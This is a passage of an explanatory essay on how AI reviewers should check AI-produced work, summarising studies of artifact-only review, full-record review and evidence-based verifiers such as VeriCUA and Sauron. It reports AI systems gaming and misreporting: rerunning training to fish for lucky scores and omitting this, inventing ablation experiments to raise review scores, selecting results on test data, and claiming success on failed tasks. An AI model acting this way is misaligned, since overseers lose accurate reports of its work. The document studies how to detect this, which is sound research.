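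All these reviewers know what the work was supposed to achieve, and most can open the surrounding files, so none of them does artifact-only review in the strict sense. They lack only the producer's account, which puts them closer to a reviewer that judges by evidence. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and that fixing all of them leads to needless code. It suggests telling the reviewer to report only gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements. A strict artifact-only reviewer could follow only the part about correctness, because it has never seen the requirements.

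### Cross-Context Review

Song's *Cross-Context Review* tests the strict version. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 30 artifacts, which were ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. The five planted errors in each artifact were of different kinds:

- a wrong fact;
- an internal contradiction;
- something that would not work in the intended environment;
- something the audience could misread;
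- an important omission.

One planted error made a function that counts business days treat Saturday as a working day. One script credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic had created.

The same model then reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews. The table gives averages from the revised version of the paper, in which Song leaves out one run of the same-session condition.

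| What the reviewer had | Faults reported per artifact | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session, artifact only | 4.5 | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, full history | 5.6 | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, task prompt and artifact | 4.3 | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second look after a first review | 5.5 | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The artifact-only reviewer had the highest F1. It found slightly fewer errors than the reviewer with the full history, but it also raised fewer false alarms. It caught more of the critical errors (40% against 32%) and fewer of the major and minor ones, although Song did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

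The third row is harder to explain, because knowing the user's request seemed to make a fresh reviewer almost five points worse. Song suggests that any context from production, even a harmless description of the task, may anchor a reviewer. A later experiment on the same artifacts gives this idea only weak support. Song had three models from other developers review the artifacts with and without the original request. Withholding the request raised F1 by two to three points for the two weaker models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and lowered F1 by 0.2 points for GPT-5.4. Song did not test these differences for significance, and the pattern depends on how one scores crashed sessions.

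The experiment could also understate the benefit of a fresh session because its errors were planted. The view holds that a production session contains the producer's reasons for its mistakes, which can mislead a reviewer. The producer presumably never argued for the planted errors, so the same-session reviewer may have had less to mislead it than it would in ordinary work.

### What the revision withdrew

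The first version of the paper, from March 2026, claimed that artifact-only review significantly beat all three alternatives and came first in all three runs. While reusing the data, Song checked the session records and found that they supported neither claim. The significance tests had used just the first run, the only one in which artifact-only review came first.

| F1 by run | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
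|---|---|---|---|
| New session, artifact only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Same session, full history | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (excluded) |
| New session, task prompt and artifact | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Same session, second look | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

Song excluded the third same-session run because 92% of its fault descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song couldn't confirm that they were a model's unedited output. The records for the remaining same-session runs and the other three conditions don't contain raw output either, so those runs are also unverified.

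Without that run, and with the others averaged, the lead over ordinary same-session review is 1.5 points, with a p-value of 0.26. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The lead over the reviewer with the task prompt has a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Only the lead over a second look in the same session is clear, with a p-value of 0.004. All three leads would have been statistically significant if the doubtful run had been included, so most of the original conclusion depended on 30 reviews of uncertain origin.

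The reviewers also differed in language. The same-session reviewers wrote in Korean, while the fresh ones wrote in English. Models may reason better in English, which would favour the fresh sessions. But the program that matched reports to planted errors compared keywords with a Korean answer key, so it may have given the English reviews too little credit. Song concludes that the direction of the bias is uncertain.

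A follow-up used the same 30 artifacts with Korean prompts, so that about 95% of the output was in Korean. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, did not include a same-session reviewer, so it can't settle the main comparison, but it does bear on the one result that survived. A single artifact-only review scored an F1 of 37.6%. Adding a second review lowered the score in every variant, even though each review took place in its own session:

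- 30.3% when the second reviewer saw questions raised after the first review, together with answers to them;
- 29.3% when it saw only the questions;
- 26.3% when it started again from the artifact alone.

In that last variant, the second review raised the planted errors found from 2.6 to 3.1 per artifact, but nearly doubled the false alarms, from 5.2 to 9.7. Song thinks that being told to look again pushes a reviewer to report something new, and that it makes up errors if few real ones remain.

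The second look in the original experiment may therefore have scored badly because it was a second look rather than because it stayed in the same session. The two studies aren't exactly comparable, since the follow-up pooled the faults from both rounds and the original apparently did not. Neither study compares a second look in the old session with a second look in a new one, which would separate the two explanations.

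The follow-up also shows how much the scores depend on the scoring method. A single artifact-only review scored 28.6% in the original study and 37.6% in the follow-up, a rise Song attributes to a better matching program. That nine-point rise is six times the gap between fresh and same-session review.

### What the artifact-only reviewers missed

Errors in how the work fit its intended environment were the hardest to find. The artifact-only reviewer caught 13% of them, compared with 48% of the wrong facts. Withholding the context can't be the main reason it missed so many, because the reviewer with the full history caught only 18% and the reviewer with the task prompt caught 9%. The artifact and the production sessions may both have contained little about the environment. A reviewer that could run the code in its real setting would be a better test of whether access helps.

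Song's own manuscript is a clearer example. One fresh session reviewed the draft and found 15 errors, including two critical mismatches between the abstract and the results tables. This is good support for fresh review, because whoever has just written a number tends to assume it is right. But the session missed problems in the reference list, which another fresh session found when it focused on references. Of the list's 15 entries, three named co-authors who did not exist and four had wrong initials. Three works cited in the text were missing from the list.

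An invented co-author looks just like a real one on the page, so careful reading doesn't help, as with the two matching sales reports. Song suggests that models tend not to question citations because they can't check them without external tools.

More such errors reached the published version. It credited Tsui with finding that the blind spot grew from 45.2% to 79.2% as tasks became harder, but Song later could not find those figures in Tsui's paper. It also contained the false claim that artifact-only review had won every run. Song found the first error by checking each citation against its source and the second by returning to the session records. A reviewer with only the manuscript could have asked for the results of each run but couldn't have known the claim was wrong.

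### A larger test on design documents

The fresh and same-session reviewers in *Cross-Context Review* differ both in their session and in what they can read. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) separates these two differences by giving every reviewer a new session and varying access to the conversation that produced the work.

In a review method developed at Google, one agent, called the elephant, works out a software design with a human over a long conversation. Another, called the goldfish, reads the resulting document in a new session and explains what it means. If the goldfish misunderstands, the document probably isn't clear enough to build from.

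Farrag took 47 public design documents, planted nine defects in each, and had a model write a drafting conversation for each document. Claude Opus then reviewed every document three times with the conversation and three times without it. Three other model calls, using models from different families, judged whether the review identified each defect.

| Planted defect | Found with the conversation | Found with the document alone |
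|---|---|---|
| An agreed decision is missing from the document | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| The document contradicts something agreed only in the conversation | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| The document is wrong, contradictory or incomplete by itself | 87.5% | 88.4% |

The result in the middle row follows from the study's design, because Farrag discarded any conflict that a test reviewer could spot from the document alone. The 62.4% in the first row may be higher than expected. A reader who is told that a program must log events, but not how to stop it writing to disk during tests, can notice that something is missing without having attended the meeting.

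The last row matters most for the artifact-only view. If seeing the production context blinds a reviewer, the reviewer should find fewer of the faults visible on the page. After adjusting for judging errors, Farrag estimates that including the conversation reduced the share of these faults found by 0.6 percentage points, with a plausible range from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 2.9. The prompt presented the conversation as the reviewer's own earlier exchange, which might have made the reviewer more lenient. Longer conversations also did little harm. In 15 documents with conversations of about 10,000 words, five times the usual length, the reviewer still found 121 of 135 visible faults, or 90%. Real production sessions can be several times longer.

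Supporters of artifact-only review can object to Farrag's test on two grounds. First, its main comparison measured how many planted defects a reviewer found, but not how many of the reviewer's other reports were false. In Song's data, the advantage of artifact-only review was fewer false alarms, and Farrag's result doesn't contradict that. Second, the scripted conversations recorded sound decisions that the document then got wrong. None included a producer defending a mistake, which is the situation that most worries supporters. Experiments in which judges read a producer's faulty reasoning test that situation more directly.

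Google's full method did not outperform a single fresh reviewer in Farrag's runs. The method reviews a document in five stages, including a comprehension test by a reader who sees nothing else. In Farrag's runs, every stage and the single reviewer worked from the document alone. The full method took about nine minutes and its final report caught 44.9% of all planted defects, while the single reviewer took about two minutes and caught 50.4%. Part of that gap may come from the judging, since the difference was uncertain under an earlier version of the judges' instructions.

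Withholding the conversation still makes most sense for testing comprehension, because a reader who already knows what the developer meant can't show whether the document explains it. But a document can pass this test and be wrong. In one of Farrag's examples, the developer asked for pending chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, and the design gave them five minutes. A reviewer who hadn't seen the conversation could explain the five-minute rule correctly and approve it.

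## The case for showing reviewers the full record

The argument for showing reviewers the full record is that they can catch many of the most serious faults, such as the five-minute limit in Farrag's example, only by reading the conversation. A finished report gives conclusions but omits most of the choices behind them, such as which data the producer used, which attempts it discarded and what it assumed.

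In the sales example, a reviewer with the record can look up both figures in the sources and see that the currencies differ. An extract might not be enough, because whoever prepares it has to guess what will matter. The analyst never thought about currency, so an extract it prepared might leave out the currency symbols.

### Four faults in automated research

The most direct evidence comes from "AI scientist" systems, which take a research task, devise a method, run experiments and write a paper about the results. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults that can make a method look better than it is. The researchers invented a task that no model could have seen in training. The systems had to develop programs that learn to predict whether a sequence of coloured shapes satisfies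 a hidden rule, such as having exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol.

Inappropriate benchmark selection means testing a method only on easy problems. Luo and colleagues made 20 test sets of increasing difficulty, gave them random names and asked each system to choose four. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each set, 47.1% of its selections came from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18.0% when it could not. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four sets on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice.

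Data leakage means letting a method learn from the examples that are supposed to test it. To detect this, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A program that has learned the true rule should then score about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score suggests the program has seen the test answers. Neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory let its methods learn from the test examples. But The AI Scientist v2 scored above 97% in four of 20 runs, apparently because it had replaced the data with a smaller sample or data it had generated itself. Its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs and disclosed neither.

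Metric misuse means reporting whichever measure makes the method look best. The task came with two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. Luo and colleagues corrupted the test labels so that one measure came out lower, but neither system consistently reported the higher one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mostly on the order in which the instructions listed the measures. It reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where that measure was listed first, and both measures in 17 of the 20 runs where it was listed second. The AI Scientist v2 sometimes used a measure of its own instead.

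### Reporting the best of many runs

Post-hoc selection bias means running many experiments and reporting only those that turned out well. Suppose a system invents a method that does nothing. The old method scores 70%, and so does the new one on average, but chance moves the score of each training run up or down with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The system runs 20 trivial variants and reports the best. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean:

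$$70 + 1.87 \times 1.5 \approx 72.8$$

The paper then reports an improvement of 2.8 points. A single run of this useless method would do that well only about 3% of the time, but the best of 20 runs would do so nearly half the time. Another team might get 72.8% from a single run of a method that works, and its paper could report the same table. A reviewer needs the number of runs to judge how seriously to take the figure, and that number is in the logs but not in the paper. Repeating the experiment would also expose the useless method, since its score would probably fall back towards 70%, but this takes more computing time.

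Luo and colleagues tested whether the two systems select results like this. Each system has a component that compares finished experiments and picks the most promising. Researchers should use validation data to choose between versions of a method and look at the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects, chosen so that the ranking was the same on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. A component that did not use test scores would make the same choices both times.

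| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Test scores influenced the choice in both systems, and did so heavily in The AI Scientist v2. The experiment doesn't measure how much this inflates results in ordinary projects, where validation and test scores rarely point in opposite directions.

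Newer models have selected results in this way without anyone setting it up. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training technique as good as one from a human paper they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no gain. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, while GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them.

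The transcripts were much more informative. They showed that both models recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). A later model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably memorised the human paper. It had searched the code for the technique's name but never mentioned the technique in its write-up. Owen and Bye leave open whether the reruns were deliberate cheating or confusion. They also didn't compare reviewers with and without transcripts, so their example shows what a record can contain but doesn't measure how much it helps.

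### An auditor with and without the record

Luo and colleagues tested an auditor with and without access to the code and logs. They built it from Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's lighter models of 2025, with a separate prompt for each fault. With access, each prompt included the task description, the paper, the code, the logs and four points to check. For data leakage, one point was whether the system had used test data in training or tuning. For post-hoc selection, the auditor received the code and logs of every attempted experiment, so that it could compare them with what the paper reported. It had to answer yes or no and give direct evidence. Without access, it got only the task description, the paper and the points to check.

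There were 200 projects for each fault, and half of them had it. The true-positive rate below is recall, and the false-positive rate is the share of sound projects that the auditor flagged.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | True positives, paper alone | False positives, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | True positives, with logs and code | False positives, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
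| Benchmark selection | 57.5% | 67.0% | 52.0% | 72.5% | 87.0% | 42.0% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 47.0% | 56.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 22.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 42.0% | 44.0% | 73.5% | 76.0% | 29.0% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 32.0% | 25.0% | 70.0% | 67.0% | 27.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

The auditor that saw only the paper did hardly better than guessing, which would give an accuracy of 50%. It flagged 47.0% of faulty projects and 44.3% of sound ones, so it was only 1.06 times as likely to flag a faulty project as a sound one. With the logs and code, this likelihood ratio rose to 2.6.

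Suppose that one paper in ten has the fault. Of the papers that the first auditor accepts, 9.6% would be faulty, compared with 10% if there were no review. The auditor with the record would reduce this to 3.3%, but it would also flag 30% of the sound papers, and more than three-quarters of its flags would be false alarms. It would therefore be more useful for choosing which papers a person should check than for rejecting papers automatically.

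The average improvement probably overstates how much the record helps reviewers detect faults that arise naturally. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues inserted them by hand. To plant a leak, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and edited the logs to match. They don't mention changing the paper, and if they didn't, the auditor that saw only the paper had nothing to find. Accuracy rose by 34.5 points for data leakage and 24.5 for metric misuse, but the smaller gains of 15 points for benchmark selection and 16.5 for post-hoc selection are a better guide to how much the record helps with natural faults.

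The measured gain for post-hoc selection may be too small. The published prompt for that fault ends with a question about whether the paper involves data leakage, which looks like a copying mistake. If the auditor ran with that wording, it may have answered the wrong question in some cases. A current model would also probably raise fewer false alarms. On the other hand, unlike most reviewers, the auditor was always told which fault to look for.

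### Experiments that nobody ran

A record can also show that a reported experiment never took place. The system Jr. AI Scientist starts from a published paper and its code, tries to improve the method and writes a new paper. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) reports that when an AI reviewer complained during development that a draft had too few ablation studies (experiments that remove or change one part of a method to see what it contributes), the writing agent often invented the studies, and the review score went up.

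Miyai and colleagues concluded that current AI reviewers can't detect such inventions because they see only the text, not the results. This is slightly too strong, since invented numbers may contradict each other or look implausible. But these reviewers are unlikely to detect an invention that is consistent with the rest of the paper.

Telling the writing agent not to invent data did not solve the problem. Giving it a well-organised summary of the real results helped more, but at least two of the three papers the team selected as its best still described side experiments that nobody had run. The team found these invented experiments by checking the text against the code and results, and warned that human reviewers could easily miss them because they tend to appear in secondary analyses.

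High review scores did not guard against fabrication either. DeepReviewer, a model trained to review research, gave the team's chosen extension of one paper 6 out of 10. It gave other drafts 6.25 and 6.50, though they contained more invented numbers and claims. Miyai and colleagues don't say how often the agent invented results. They recommend building a reviewer that can open the result files, but they did not test one.

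The code contained other faults. In one project, the method had to distinguish images of familiar categories from images of unfamiliar ones. The agent repeatedly wrote programs that adjusted the scores within each batch, although every batch held images of only one kind. The adjustment therefore depended on which kind the batch held, which improved performance for an invalid reason. According to Miyai and colleagues, a human expert would see the mistake immediately. A reviewer without that expertise could see the code and still accept the result.

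Jr. AI Scientist is also vulnerable to post-hoc selection. It keeps revising a method, for up to 50 rounds, until its score beats the original paper's. Miyai and colleagues acknowledge that some of its successes may be due to chance.

### Correct answers and supported answers

A producer can also give a correct answer without having checked it. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) asked agents to find where particular functions and classes are defined in 16 open-source Python projects. The agents could list folders and open files. The study ran three models on 160 questions, with two versions of the instructions and two repetitions, and produced 1,917 usable traces.

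First, an ordinary program counted an answer as supported if every file path, function name and other identifier in it appeared in a file the agent had opened. Under the default instructions, the two larger models answered correctly about half the time, but none of their correct answers counted as supported. The models may have remembered the projects from training or relied on folder listings, which did not count as support.

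Elkoussy and Perez also used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a judge, in two versions with different tasks. The trace-aware judge received the question, the tool calls with their results, and the answer, and checked whether the trace supported every factual claim in the answer. The trace-blind judge received only the question and the answer, and assessed whether the answer was correct. Because the tasks differ, the results can't show whether access to the trace makes a judge more accurate.

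The trace-blind judge had to rely on what it knew about the projects. Under the default instructions, 87.5% of the answers it approved from the largest agent, Qwen3.5-397B, were correct. For the smallest agent, Qwen3.5-9B, only 11.5% were. Since 10.9% of all that agent's answers were correct, the judge's approval barely raised the chance that an answer was correct.

Checking for support can miss wrong answers, because an agent can open the wrong file and cite it accurately. Under the default instructions, 48.4% of Qwen3.5-9B's answers satisfied the rule but were wrong. To establish that an answer is both correct and well founded, a reviewer has to check each separately.

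Elkoussy and Perez report an agreement of 77.6%, which is easy to misread. It compares the trace-aware judge with the fixed rule, not with the trace-blind judge. It also sounds higher than it is. The rule counted 20.9% of answers as supported and the judge only 6.4%, so both said "no" most of the time. Even if their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, they would agree in about three-quarters of cases:

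$$p_e = 0.209 \times 0.064 + 0.791 \times 0.936 \approx 0.754$$

Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond this level and divides it by the largest amount possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.776 - 0.754}{1 - 0.754} \approx 0.09$$

A kappa of 0.09 is barely better than chance. The published percentages also determine roughly how the verdicts divide:

| | Judge: supported | Judge: not supported |
|---|---|---|
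| Rule: supported | 2.5% | 18.5% |
| Rule: not supported | 4% | 75% |

The rule and the judge agreed on only about a tenth of the answers that at least one of them counted as supported. Most of the answers the judge approved failed the rule, which contradicts Elkoussy and Perez's statement that the judge treats the rule as necessary but not sufficient. One possible reason is that the judge could accept a folder listing as support. Because the two checks disagreed so much on the same traces, a reviewer that gets the record also needs a clear definition of what counts as support.

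### Objections to using the whole record

Records are long, and a reviewer may overlook the one line that matters. One reply is that nobody has to read the whole record from start to finish. A program can count training runs or look up identifiers with little computation, and a model can search for one fault at a time. The auditor in the study by Luo and colleagues became more accurate on all four faults despite having more to read. However, it was looking for known faults and received what the paper calls the "necessary" logs, so it may not have had to search through everything.

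Records may also be incomplete, and Luo and colleagues warn that their method may miss faults that never show up in the logs. If the analyst had taken a sales figure from memory, for example, there would be no source document to check. Logs can also be false. Luo and colleagues edited logs to match the leaks they planted, and a producer that can write to its own logs could do the same. It is therefore safer for the software that runs the agent to record each action automatically, where the producer can't change the record. If a paper then reports an experiment with no matching log entry, the reviewer has a reason to reject it. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper.

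Another objection is that a record mixes evidence with the producer's account, which may persuade the reviewer. In Epoch AI's transcripts, however, the models' own reasoning revealed what they were doing. A list of training runs would have shown the repeats, but a reviewer could have mistaken them for a legitimate check of how much the results vary. Fable 5's remark about fishing made the purpose of the repeats clear.

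Other producers may not be so candid, and these experiments provide little evidence on whether reading the reasoning helps. Luo and colleagues gave their auditor the logs and the code together, so the improvement could have come entirely from the code and the recorded results. The trace-aware judge in *AgentLTL* saw tool calls and their results but not the agent's thoughts. Both studies therefore support showing reviewers the evidence alone at least as strongly as they support showing them the full record, including the reasoning.

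## The case for showing evidence but not the producer's account

On the third view, a reviewer needs the sources, tool results and saved files in a trace, because they can show that the work is wrong. It doesn't need the producer's reasoning and claims of success, which mostly show what the producer believed. In the sales example, the reviewer would get the ten documents, with their euro and dollar signs, but not the analyst's explanation of the 25%.

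A claim of success is weak evidence because producers make it whether or not they have succeeded. To use invented numbers, suppose an agent fails one task in five and reports success after 99% of its successes and 95% of its failures. A report of success lowers the chance of failure only from 20% to about 19%. Now suppose the reviewer instead opens the file the agent had to produce, which looks right after 98% of successes and 5% of failures. If the file looks right, the chance of failure drops to 1.3%, and the agent's report would then add almost nothing.

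Reading the account can also do harm, since a cue in it can sway even judges that gather their own evidence. The problem may get worse in training, where developers use reviewers' verdicts as rewards. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reviewer that believes reports of success would teach models to write convincing false ones.

Several recent systems put the idea into practice, but most let some part of the system read the producer's account and don't count it as proof.

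### Attested and asserted evidence

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks the work of agents that operate phones, desktop computers and websites. Such an agent can report that it has finished when an edit is unsaved or an operation has failed without a warning.

VeriCUA starts once the agent has stopped. It first finds which apps, folders and databases exist on the device. It then turns the user's instruction into a list of requirements and marks each as hard (necessary for success) or soft. For each unresolved requirement, it chooses a check, such as enlarging part of a screenshot or querying a database, and uses the result to decide what to inspect next.

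The software that runs these checks labels every result, so the model can't promote its own evidence:

- Attested evidence is an observation of the task's actual state, such as a file, a database record or a screenshot taken after the action in question.
- Asserted evidence records what the agent intended or claimed. It includes the agent's reasoning, its completion message and a screenshot taken before the action.

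VeriCUA can use an agent's assertion to decide where to search, but it can't mark a requirement as met on that assertion alone. If the agent says it saved a note in a certain folder, VeriCUA can look there, but the requirement stays open until it finds the note. On a live device, one attested observation of something stored is enough to mark a requirement as met, but a screen alone isn't, because it can display unsaved text. To mark a requirement as unmet, VeriCUA needs two separate checks that contradict it. If no hard requirement is unmet but at least one is still unknown, VeriCUA abstains.

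One task was to record a single video. The agent recorded three clips and reported success, and two simpler verifiers accepted the run. The VeriCUA verifier found the extra clips in the phone's media store and rejected the run.

The table compares VeriCUA with a plain judge that was given only the instruction and the final screenshot. Both used Gemini 3 Flash. An abstention counts as a rejection.

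| Test environment | Accuracy, plain judge | Accuracy, VeriCUA | Failed runs accepted, plain judge | Failed runs accepted, VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 78.4% | 90.5% | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 73.4% | 79.5% | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 71.6% | 86.4% | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% |

On ScienceBoard, both reviewers accepted 60% of the successful runs, so a general tendency to reject more runs doesn't explain the difference in false passes. Across the three environments, VeriCUA rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of success.

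None of this gain can come from hiding the producer's account, because the plain judge never saw it either. On AndroidWorld, most of the gain came from access to stored data. When VeriCUA could inspect only the screen, it accepted three of 41 failed runs, about half as many as the plain judge. But it abstained on more than half of all runs, and its accuracy was 77.0%. Letting it read files and databases raised accuracy to 90.5% without making it accept any more failed runs.

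Tests on recorded runs address the question more directly, because one of the three simpler judges read the agent's thoughts and the other two did not. On 284 hard recordings, the judge that read the thoughts was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 63.4% and 65.7% for the other two and 70.4% for VeriCUA. But the judge that read the thoughts did slightly better than the other two on balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight. The three also saw different numbers of screenshots and followed different procedures. VeriCUA doesn't fully withhold the agent's account in these tests either. When a recording is inconclusive, it falls back on a first impression formed from the last five screenshots and the agent's thoughts and actions, which happened in 23% of the recorded website tasks.

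VeriCUA used about 350,000 tokens on each recording in this collection, while the three simpler judges together used about 35,000. Using a better model may be a cheaper way to improve accuracy. With a single call per recording, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7% on the hard recordings, almost as high as VeriCUA with its lighter model. On the full set of 1,019 recordings, it scored 89.7%, compared with 87.2% for VeriCUA.

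### Tying each claim to a source

A reviewer that investigates also forms its own account and may come to believe something its sources don't support. Sanayei and colleagues designed their system, Sauron, to guard against this as well as the producer's claims.

In the paper's running example, a user asks an assistant to track February spending and update a report on savings for a house. The assistant replies only that it is done. The task has 51 recorded events and 30 criteria to check, including whether the Amazon total in the report matches the account data.

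An investigator agent searches the trace and the final files with queries that return small portions at a time. Whenever it wants to rely on something, it submits what the paper calls an evidence atom:

$$a = (x, t, \ell)$$

Here $x$ is the claim, $t$ is the type of evidence and $\ell$ is the exact location of the evidence. Software retrieves whatever is at $\ell$ and rejects the claim if nothing is there. An exact claim, such as a savings goal of $20,000, goes to a program that compares it with the stored value. A claim that needs interpretation goes to the faithfulness checker, a separate model call that sees only the claim and the cited passage. It doesn't see the investigator's history, so earlier reasoning can't make a weak passage look sufficient.

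When a claim is rejected, the investigator gets it back with a reason and can revise it. The investigator then proposes a verdict on each criterion, and another component accepts it only if verified claims support it. In the example, the report lists Amazon spending as $1,147, but the account data show $1,832.48, so the criterion fails.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 runs of a personal assistant, for which people had judged 2,586 criteria. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, Sauron reached an F1 of 0.96 at finding unmet criteria. Autorubric, a plain judge that read only the request and the assistant's final response, reached 0.65. The whole test cost $298 with Sauron and $76 with Autorubric. A third reviewer, Gandalf, which could inspect the final files but not the trace, reached 0.92 for $388.

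A second test used 637 pairs of runs that differed only in a planted fault:

| Reviewer | What it could read besides the task | Faults caught | False alarms | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | final response | 51% | 68% | $0.02 |
| Autorubric with trace | final response, full trace | 84% | 13% | $0.26 |
| Gandalf | final response, files | 52% | 43% | $0.67 |
| Gandalf with trace | final response, files, full trace | 74% | 7% | $0.99 |
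| Sauron | final response, files and trace through queries | 97% | 2% | $0.21 |

Gandalf with the trace had access to the same material as Sauron but missed a quarter of the faults. It did worst where the stored data contradicted the assistant's report, flagging the sound version more often than the faulty one. Access alone was evidently not enough, but the two systems differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered.

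Sauron's own ablations are more informative. Removing access to the trace lowered F1 by 0.15. Removing the faithfulness checker lowered it by 0.03 and cut the cost by a third. The second ablation did not test a checker that could also read the investigator's history, so it can't show whether isolating the checker helps.

Another ablation weakens the case for hiding the producer's account. When the investigator got the entire trace at once, including the assistant's messages, F1 rose by 0.01 and the cost tripled. If those messages misled the investigator, the harm was too small to show up in the overall F1. Sauron normally gives the investigator an excerpt of the assistant's final response anyway. It tells the investigator not to accept a criterion just because the assistant claimed success, and it requires verified claims for a verdict. These controls may be enough to make the account harmless,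 at least when the producer isn't trying to deceive the reviewer.

With this much evidence, Sauron still differed from the human judges on 65 criteria. All but three of these disagreements were about how to read the criterion rather than what the evidence showed. For example, Sauron rejected a billing date of "May 22" because the criterion included the year.

### Requirements that the producer can't narrow

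A producer's account can also influence what a reviewer thinks the task required. An agent asked to fix a program may report that all the provided tests pass, and a reviewer may then check the tests instead of the program. Agent-as-a-Verifier, Sun and colleagues' system with the five graded verdicts, is meant to prevent this by writing the requirements without the producer's help.

One model call reads the trace and final answer and breaks them into claims. For each claim, another call writes obligations, which are conditions that the system can check. The most important obligations cover the final outcome. The call that writes them sees the task and some information about the workspace before the run, but not the producer's trace, answer, claims or finished files. A critic then looks for cases where all the obligations hold but the work is still wrong, or where correct work would fail one.

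Three further calls propose a way to check each obligation, run the check and review the result. The result is one of four outcomes:

- "holds", if the check supports the condition;
- "refuted", if it shows that the condition is false;
- "unavailable", if the system can't run the check in the environment it has;
- "failed", if the check or its review did not finish properly.

A reviewer that can only pass or reject work would have to merge the last three, although only "refuted" is evidence that the work is faulty. In one image-processing task, the decisive check needed a model that the test environment couldn't run. That left the question open but wasn't evidence that the producer had made a mistake.

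The system accepts evidence only if it satisfies this rule:

$$b \succeq \beta \quad \text{and} \quad (z = \text{refuted} \Rightarrow \ell = \text{conclusive})$$

Here $\beta$ is the kind of evidence the obligation requires, and $b$ is the kind the check produced. The two kinds are "record" and "world", and "world" ranks higher. If an obligation concerns the delivered files, a line in the trace can neither confirm nor refute it. Under the second half of the rule, an outcome $z$ of "refuted" counts only if the strength of the evidence, $\ell$, is conclusive. If the evidence breaks the rule, the outcome becomes "failed". Ordinary software applies the rule and computes the verdict, so no model can award a pass directly.

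The system also separates the outcome from the producer's argument for it. If a step in the argument turns out to be wrong, the argument loses support, but the delivered work can still pass its own checks.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 445 traces from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. Each of the 89 tasks had five attempts, and the reviewer had to pick the best. The choice mattered for only 36 tasks, because in the others all five attempts had passed or all five had failed. Agent-as-a-Verifier picked a successful attempt in 30 of the 36, while a scoring judge that used the same model and read only the transcripts did so in 24. Over all 89 tasks, the totals were 80 and 74. The strongest published version of the scoring judge, which used a different model, had reached about 78.

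The scoring method may have favored Agent-as-a-Verifier. Sun and colleagues gave credit if any attempt ranked first, including ties, was successful, and a system with five verdicts will probably produce more ties than one with fine-grained scores. The comparison also changes several things at once, because Agent-as-a-Verifier could run checks in a reconstruction of the finished workspace, used much more computation, and wrote its requirements without seeing the producer's account. Sun and colleagues leave ablations to future work.

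Reviewing one trace took tens of minutes, much longer than the roughly three minutes the agent took to do the task. The scoring judge made about five comparisons per task, each taking a few seconds.

Agent-as-a-Verifier sometimes finds faults that other tests miss. One task asked for a fast program to compute an eigenvalue and eigenvector of a small matrix. The program passed the benchmark's tests, which checked correctness on one random matrix of each size. Agent-as-a-Verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one, with entries of very different magnitudes, for which the program's answer did not satisfy the equation stated in the task. The producer's trace contained a similar failure in a late stress test, but the producer had delivered the program unchanged.

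### Answering before seeing the answer

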